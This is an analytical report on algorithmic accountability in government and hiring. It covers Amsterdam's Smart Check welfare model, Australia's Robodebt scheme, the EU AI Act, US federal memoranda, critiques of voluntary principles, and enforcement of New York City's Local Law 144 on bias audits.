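### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried harder than most cities to build a fair system for selecting which welfare applications to investigate, a task that caseworkers did by judgement. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, had made the danger of unfair systems widely known.

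The tool, called Smart Check, applied an interpretable model to 15 characteristics of each applicant. The city left out nationality, gender and age, and avoided postcodes because they can reveal ethnic background. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* reconstructed the project in 2025.

The city hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the model and consulted its Participation Council, which represents people on benefits. The council opposed the project. Its members objected to treating applicants as suspects and doubted that the problem was large enough to justify the tool.

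Tests on past cases showed that the model wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others, even though nationality was not one of its inputs. The city gave some training cases more weight than others until the gap nearly disappeared. The outline for the Social Impact Statement recommends fairness-aware methods of this kind.

In 2023, the city tested the corrected model on real applications for three months. The model was now biased in a different way, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It also selected more people for investigation, although the city had hoped for fewer, and showed little sign of selecting better than caseworkers. The city ended the project that November, after spending about €500,000 on the project and a further €35,000 on Deloitte.

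Part of the reversal may be due to chance, because a short trial produces few wrong flags in each group. Either way, the correction worked on old investigations but not on new applicants.

Smart Check tested all five principles to some degree, and fairness and accuracy most directly. The product failed, but the city's procedure worked because officials measured the results on real people and stopped when the results were bad. The Principles would not have forced them to do so. The Participation Council had also asked whether the city should score applicants at all, which no bias test could answer. The city might have saved the money if it had settled that question first.

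### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is one of the best-documented failures of automated government, thanks to court cases and a royal commission that reported in July 2023. The scheme ran from 2015 to 2019. Its central calculation was a division, and it used no machine learning.

People on benefits reported their income every two weeks. The government compared those reports with the yearly income that employers had reported to the tax office. When the two did not match, it divided the yearly figure by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every two weeks.

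Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 from July to December, loses her job, and claims benefits from January to June. She correctly reports no income for those 13 fortnights. The calculation spreads her earnings evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, which assigns her A$1,000 in each. She therefore appears to have hidden A$13,000, and the government demands that she repay her benefits. The method is accurate only for people whose income never varies, and many people on benefits have irregular work.

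Before the scheme, officials checked such discrepancies with employers. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips several years old. The scheme also raised the number of cases from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. The early letters did not give the number of the scheme's helpline.

People could appeal, and some won. From March 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled that averaged income was not enough to prove a debt. The government did not appeal those rulings. The tribunal did not publish its decisions at that level and they set no binding precedent, so the department kept using the method against everyone else. The department's lawyers had warned as early as 2014 that averaging might be unlawful.

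The government conceded in court in November 2019 that a debt based on averaging was invalid. The Federal Court approved a class-action settlement in 2021 and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. About 381,000 of them had paid a total of A$751 million. The government refunded the money and paid A$112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. The royal commission heard from the mothers of young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

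Robodebt shows why the responsibility principle is needed and where its wording falls short. Formally, the scheme had a visible way to seek redress, and a person who knew about the tribunal could get one debt cancelled, but nobody was responsible for finding out why the tribunal kept cancelling debts. A public body's redress process should therefore treat a successful appeal as a sign of a possible fault in the system, and suspend similar decisions until someone has checked the method. If the department had done this in March 2017, the scheme could have ended more than two and a half years earlier.

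### What the law requires of public bodies in December 2026

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires public bodies, and private firms that provide public services, to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty also covers companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The assessment describes how and how often the organization will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer, and how humans will oversee it. It also sets out what happens if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

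This is close to a legally required Social Impact Statement, although there is no evidence that the EU's legislators drew on the Principles. The body must send its results to the national supervisory authority and update the assessment when the facts change, but it doesn't have to publish the whole document. Public authorities must register their use of most high-risk systems in an EU database and include a summary of the findings, but entries on policing and migration go into a section closed to the public.

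None of this applies yet. Article 27 was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has since postponed it along with other high-risk rules. For systems in areas such as benefits and employment, the new date is 2 December 2027, which Galdón-Clavell also gives. Under the Act as adopted, public authorities have until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply. A city that installed a fraud-check tool this year might not have to assess it under the Act for several years, although data protection law already applies.

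The latest known government-wide rules for US federal agencies are in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It concerns "high-impact" AI, systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. By 3 April 2026, agencies had to test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the staff who operate them and provide human oversight. They also had to seek feedback from users and the public, and offer people affected by a decision a way to appeal. An agency must stop using a system that doesn't comply, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

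The memorandum is stricter than the Principles about stopping a system and about appeals, but weaker on fairness. The 2024 version required agencies to look for unequal effects on different groups and reduce them. The 2025 version has no separate requirement to do this, although the impact assessment must consider civil rights. The memorandum is also an instruction from one part of the government to another, so a person whose appeal an agency ignores generally can't enforce it in court. It doesn't cover state and city governments, which run most of the American systems in this section.

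## Can voluntary principles hold an operator to account?

The Principles for Accountable Algorithms are voluntary. Two critics assess the document by name: Rohde, in the comparison for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, and Thilo Hagendorff (2020), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, which compares 22 sets of guidelines. *A Mulching Proposal* cites the document in passing and then satirises ideas that the Principles share with many other documents. The remaining objections in this section are to guidelines, transparency measures and impact assessments in general, and they apply to the Principles only as far as the document has the features being criticised.

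### It binds no one

Rohde compared the three sets of guidelines with codes that professions already treat as their own, such as the German Press Code for journalists. None of the three explained how it could become a binding standard, and all largely ignored the politicians who could make them binding. Rohde added that academics had done little research on what makes a professional code binding, which may explain the gap.

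Hagendorff argues that voluntary ethics can do harm, because companies that write their own guidelines can suggest to legislators that self-regulation is enough, which discourages binding law. Hagendorff also cites an experiment in which 63 students and 105 professional developers decided what to do in 11 ethically difficult situations at work. Those who had seen the ACM's code of ethics chose no differently from those who had not.

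The criticism that voluntary principles discourage legislation applies more to principles written by companies than to a document written mostly by academics. The experiment is a limited test of the Principles because it measured the effect of reading a code just before making a decision. An operator works through the Social Impact Statement over time, and Kanellopoulos's trial at a financial institution suggested that such a procedure can expose omissions.

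Publishing a statement also creates some legal exposure. In the United States, a company that makes false claims to consumers about its product may be committing a deceptive practice, and the Federal Trade Commission can take it to court. This makes a published statement partly binding on the company, but it also gives a cautious lawyer good reason to advise against publishing one.

Theodore Lechterman offers a more hopeful defence in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (2021). Giving accounts can be a first step towards regulation, and can reveal and discourage gross wrongdoing even while people disagree about the finer standards. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that any law resulted from the Principles.

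### It relies on technical fixes

Hagendorff listed 22 issues and checked which of them each set of guidelines discussed. The Principles cover five of them in 1,359 words. Only the OpenAI Charter covers fewer, with four, and guidelines from science cover 10.8 on average. Brevity doesn't explain the low count, since the Beijing AI Principles cover 13 issues in 766 words.

The choice of subject does explain much of it, since the Principles deal only with accountability and deliberately leave out privacy. A count of topics also doesn't measure detail, so a document that mentions fairness in one line scores the same as one that describes how to measure it. Rohde saw the narrow focus as both a strength and a weakness, because the Principles break accountability into parts that other guidelines cover with a single word.

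Hagendorff also describes the document as "focused predominantly on technical solutions" in a discussion of its authors' gender. By Hagendorff's count, one of the thirteen was a woman, the lowest share among the guidelines that named their authors. Hagendorff connects this with the psychologist Carol Gilligan's distinction between an ethics of justice, based on rules, and an ethics of care, based on relationships.

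Hagendorff's phrase is wrong as a description of the whole of *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms*. The authors' gender is weak evidence about the document's content, which readers can check directly. Of its 20 steps, about seven are mainly technical work, such as building an API or calculating error rates. The rest are mostly about people and procedures, such as naming a responsible person, letting people correct their data, planning for the end of the system's life and talking to people who know the social context.

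Hagendorff makes a broader version of the criticism that is harder to answer. He argues that guidelines treat a system as an isolated object that experts can optimise, and neglect the relationships around it. For example, the city in the earlier examples could complete all 20 steps without asking whether its benefit rules are too complicated for people with irregular work.

Rohde identified a related gap in the fairness principle, which only compares groups, so a decision that treats every group alike can satisfy it and still be wrong. Robodebt, for example, would have been unlawful even if it had raised false debts at the same rate among men and women, or in every ethnic group. The Principles include a general duty to mitigate harm, but fairness is the only principle that prohibits a particular kind of result. Rohde wanted the Principles to refer to human rights and the rule of law, which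 would have covered such a case.

### Nobody has the power to demand an answer

The Principles give nobody the powers of a forum in Bovens's sense. In *What to account for when accounting for algorithms* (2020), Maranke Wieringa reviewed 242 articles and used Bovens's definition to organise the 93 most relevant. Under the definition Wieringa drew from them, developers, decision-makers and users may each have to answer to different forums at different stages of a system's life. A single statement addressed to "the public" is a poor substitute for answering to those forums, because the public can't summon anyone.

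Deborah Johnson argues in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making* (2022) that a forum also needs norms to judge by. If a bridge collapses because a beam failed, investigators can ask whether the manufacturer, designer and installer each met the standards for their work. Algorithm designers have few such standards. Claimants who read that two groups' false positive rates differ by 5.6 percentage points can compare that figure only with the city's own limit. Norms are also hard to write, because several reasonable measures of fairness can't all be satisfied at once.

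Even a forum with real power may not be enough to hold an operator to account. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues argue in *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) that when companies carry out their own oversight for a regulator, the regulator's goals shift towards the companies' priorities. They therefore propose making the regulator answer to the public, mainly through the courts.

It is difficult to hold operators to account in American courts, however, because the courts look for harm to an individual. Robert Williams could sue the Detroit police over facial recognition because officers had wrongly arrested him, but someone who merely belonged to a group that the software recognised badly would have had no case. Williams's 2024 settlement changed the department's rules for everyone, so one person's claim can sometimes help a group.

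Lechterman shows how an organisation can seem accountable and unaccountable at once. The World Bank is closely accountable to the governments that authorise it, but hardly at all to the people its projects affect. The city's head of benefits could likewise report to the mayor every week while claimants get no answer.

The best defence of the Principles comes from Johnson's own theory, in which accountability is a social practice that people partly create by acting as if it already existed. When campaigners demand an explanation from a company, even an evasive reply strengthens the belief that they were entitled to one. The Principles tried to create that belief in 2016 by telling developers that they owed the public an account. But a belief takes time to spread, and it doesn't help a claimant whose payments stop this week.

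### The operator decides what counts as harm

The operator writes its own Social Impact Statement, so it chooses which effects to look for. In earlier work, Metcalf and several of the same colleagues argued that an "impact" in an assessment is a measure that institutions construct to stand in for the harm. The city's false positive rate, for instance, counts a wrongly flagged tenant who lost her flat the same as a wrongly flagged claimant with savings.

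Metcalf and colleagues add that companies have a reason to remain ignorant. A company may be liable if it knew of a danger and did nothing, so a careful study of its product can increase its legal risk. They draw a comparison with tobacco companies, which knew about the risks of smoking and hid them. Legal risk may be another reason most of the vendors' sheets Kuehnert and colleagues examined gave no performance results.

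The Principles reduce this problem by requiring the operator to talk to people who know the social context and to let outsiders test the system for problems the operator didn't consider, as the university did with short-term jobs. But the operator still chooses whom to consult, and outsiders can test only for harms that appear in the system's outputs, so they would miss the loss of a flat. A simple improvement would be to let a claimants' group write its own page of the statement and require the city to publish it unedited.

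### Seeing a fault does not fix it

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued in 2018 that people expect too much of transparency. People who can see inside a system may not understand it, and even if they do, they may not have the power to change it. *Designing Accountable Systems* concludes from their work that, in practice, somebody has to be able to make sense of whatever an operator discloses. Johnson points out that an operator also decides what to reveal, how to present it and what to leave out.

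This objection is strong against documents that recommend only disclosure. It is weaker against the Principles, which also recommend redress and a named person who must put problems right. It applies fully where nobody has that duty, as in the Robodebt scheme.

### It assumes that the system should exist

*A Mulching Proposal* is a mock research paper about a company that turns elderly people into food. An algorithm picks out people over 60 with few social ties, and drones collect them. Keyes, Hutson and Durbin wrote the paper as if they were consultants making the system ethical.

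The consultants begin with fairness. Tests on 900 photographs show that the algorithm selects 44.6% of white men who are not transgender, but only about 1% to 3% of transgender people in most ethnic groups. After the company adds data on 3,000 more people, the rates in all groups lie between 41% and 57%, so the system is much fairer but kills far more people. The consultants then arrange for the drone to explain each selection and allow ten seconds for an objection. Relatives get 30 days to appeal. A public website lets anyone test the model, and the company promises not to sue researchers who audit it.

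The consultants use a general framework of fairness, accountability and transparency, and don't test the five principles one by one. But most of the company's measures have a counterpart in the Principles, including a way to seek redress, reasons for each decision, checks for errors in each group and permission for outside audits.

The Principles have somewhat more substance than the satire suggests. They require an operator to describe realistic worst cases and mitigate harm, and no honest answer to those requirements could support this system. Their weakness is that the operator can write down a terrible answer and continue. The outline also omits the question of whether to score people at all, which Amsterdam's Participation Council raised.

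Johnson reports a proposal to settle such questions democratically before anyone deploys a system, and considers it compatible with accountability. A public decision to ban algorithms in some field would create a norm that people could hold operators to. The Principles would work best after such a decision, as a guide to running the systems that a community has accepted.

### What happened when New York made audits compulsory

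Several of these objections suggest that a law would work better, and New York City has tried one. Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an employer may not use such a tool without a bias audit and the required notices.

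An independent auditor must compare selection rates by race and sex every year. The employer must post the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or up to about $547,500 a year for one continuing violation.

A few months after the law took effect, Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for these documents, searching as a job applicant would (*Null Compliance*, 2024).

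| What the students looked for | Employers that had posted it | Share of 391 |
|---|---|---|
| Audit report | 18 | 4.6% |
| Notice to applicants | 13 | 3.3% |

These figures don't mean that 95% of employers broke the law, which applies only if a tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or can overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Employers judge this for themselves, so two companies can use the same software and only the one that gives its score more weight has to publish an audit. An employer with no published audit may not use such a tool, and one with no published notice may have sent it by email. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can't tell whether a missing document is a violation.

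The true compliance rate depends on how many of the 391 employers the law covers. If only a quarter of them used a tool within its scope, the 18 audits would put compliance at about 18%, which is still poor but about four times the raw figure.

Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, the warning threshold that the Barcelona auditors also used. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may not have published them. The law sets no minimum ratio, but a low one could help an applicant or a federal agency bring a discrimination case. An employer may therefore decide that a fine for not publishing is the smaller risk.

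The law also places the duty on employers, although most lease their tools from vendors that hold the data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules leave the auditor to work out how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An employer may exclude some historical data from the audit if it discloses the exclusion.

### How the city enforced the law

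In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential cases, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide. These cases are only potential because the auditors faced the same uncertainty about scope as the students.

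The department relied on complaints and received only two in those two years. Applicants can hardly complain about a tool nobody has told them about. The Comptroller's summary, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), likewise reports that the department struggled to find violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city promised to do better.

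WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November warning to clients, describes a department that now has more money, more staff and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission. The warning is about the department's work in general, so it doesn't show that enforcement of the hiring law has improved. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees, which may finally produce some evidence on results.

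The legal requirement has still achieved more than the Principles did alone. Eighteen employers had published an audit within months, whereas no operator is known to have published a Social Impact Statement in ten years. But the law only punishes employers for failing to publish an audit, whatever its results, so it informs applicants without making the tool fairer.

The city could remove much of the uncertainty by requiring any employer that uses hiring software but considers it outside the law to file a one-page declaration in a public register. The declaration would name the software, give the reason and identify the person who made the judgement. A missing audit would then either have an explanation that others could challenge or be a clear violation.

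### Why organisations abandon algorithms

A different way to judge accountability is to ask what makes an organisation stop using a harmful system. Nari Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 algorithms that people had campaigned against, in fields such as policing, benefits, hiring and health care. Organisations had abandoned 24 of them. The researchers built a timeline for each case from public sources and found six phases, which can repeat or overlap:

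1. Discovery: someone notices the harm or the system itself.
2. Diagnosis: critics gather evidence.
3. Dissemination: they publicise it.
4. Dialogue: they confront the organisation.
5. Decision: the organisation decides whether to keep the system.
6. Death: it shuts the system down.

In Arkansas, an algorithm cut the hours of home care that disabled people received through Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. One of them wrote to the state asking it to go back to human assessments. Nobody there could explain the cuts. Arkansas gave up the algorithm only after a state court ruling and three years of work by the people affected, their lawyers and the press. Other systems were abandoned within hours of someone discovering the harm, and some, such as an algorithm that allocates cash benefits in Jordan, were still in use when the study was published.

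The 60% success rate may not be typical, because the researchers chose well-documented cases and so would have missed campaigns that attracted no attention. They also acknowledge that public sources can't reveal every motive, and an organisation may have dropped a system because it was losing money.

The study nevertheless helps show where the Principles could be useful. Johnson and colleagues found that public awareness of a system, access to it and the regulatory environment all affected the outcome. A Social Impact Statement and an open API would make discovery and diagnosis much quicker, but would have less effect on the decision, which usually followed pressure from people outside the organisation. The facial-analysis companies also released better products after researchers had named them and published their error rates.

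### Which duties bind private operators now

As of December 2026, a private operator's duties depend on where it operates and what its system decides. These are the main rules for decisions about individuals in the European Union and the United States, along with some that have not yet taken effect.

| Law | Main duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | Explain certain fully automated decisions and let people contest them | In force since 2018 |
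| EU AI Act, bans | Do not use certain systems, such as most that infer employees' emotions at work | In force since February 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Manage risks, keep records and provide human oversight | Postponed to December 2027 for hiring and credit |
| US Regulation B | Give specific reasons for refusing credit | In force |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Publish a yearly bias audit and notify applicants | In force since July 2023 |
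| California's civil rights rules | Avoid discrimination through automated hiring systems and keep records for four years | In force since October 2025 |
| Illinois's employment law | Avoid discriminatory use of AI and tell workers about it | In force since January 2026 |
| California's privacy rules on automated decisions | Give notice, access and, in many cases, a way to opt out | From January 2027 |
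| Colorado's law on automated decisions | Give notice, reasons and a chance of human review | From January 2027 |

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI, which partly answers the objection that accountability rules never address whether a system should exist. Ordinary discrimination law also applies to decisions made with software, even if the law doesn't mention algorithms. These overlapping laws can confuse operators. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes an "increasingly complex compliance landscape" for California employers.

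Colorado weakened its binding duties on operators before they took effect. The state's 2024 law would have required operators to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to assess the impact of high-risk systems every year. Legislators first postponed it until June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law that drops both requirements. Operators will have to tell people about the system, explain an unfavourable decision, and let them correct their data and seek human review. In terms of the Principles, Colorado kept explainability and redress but dropped the requirements closest to fairness testing and the Social Impact Statement.

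The United States has no general federal law of this kind. In early December 2026, Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described three major proposals in Congress: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three concern the most advanced models, so they would do little for someone refused a flat because of an ordinary scoring tool. The Algorithmic Accountability Act is much closer to the Principles. It would require large companies to assess the impact of systems used in important decisions about housing, work, credit and similar matters, and to report to the Federal Trade Commission. Members of Congress have introduced versions of it since 2019, but none has passed.
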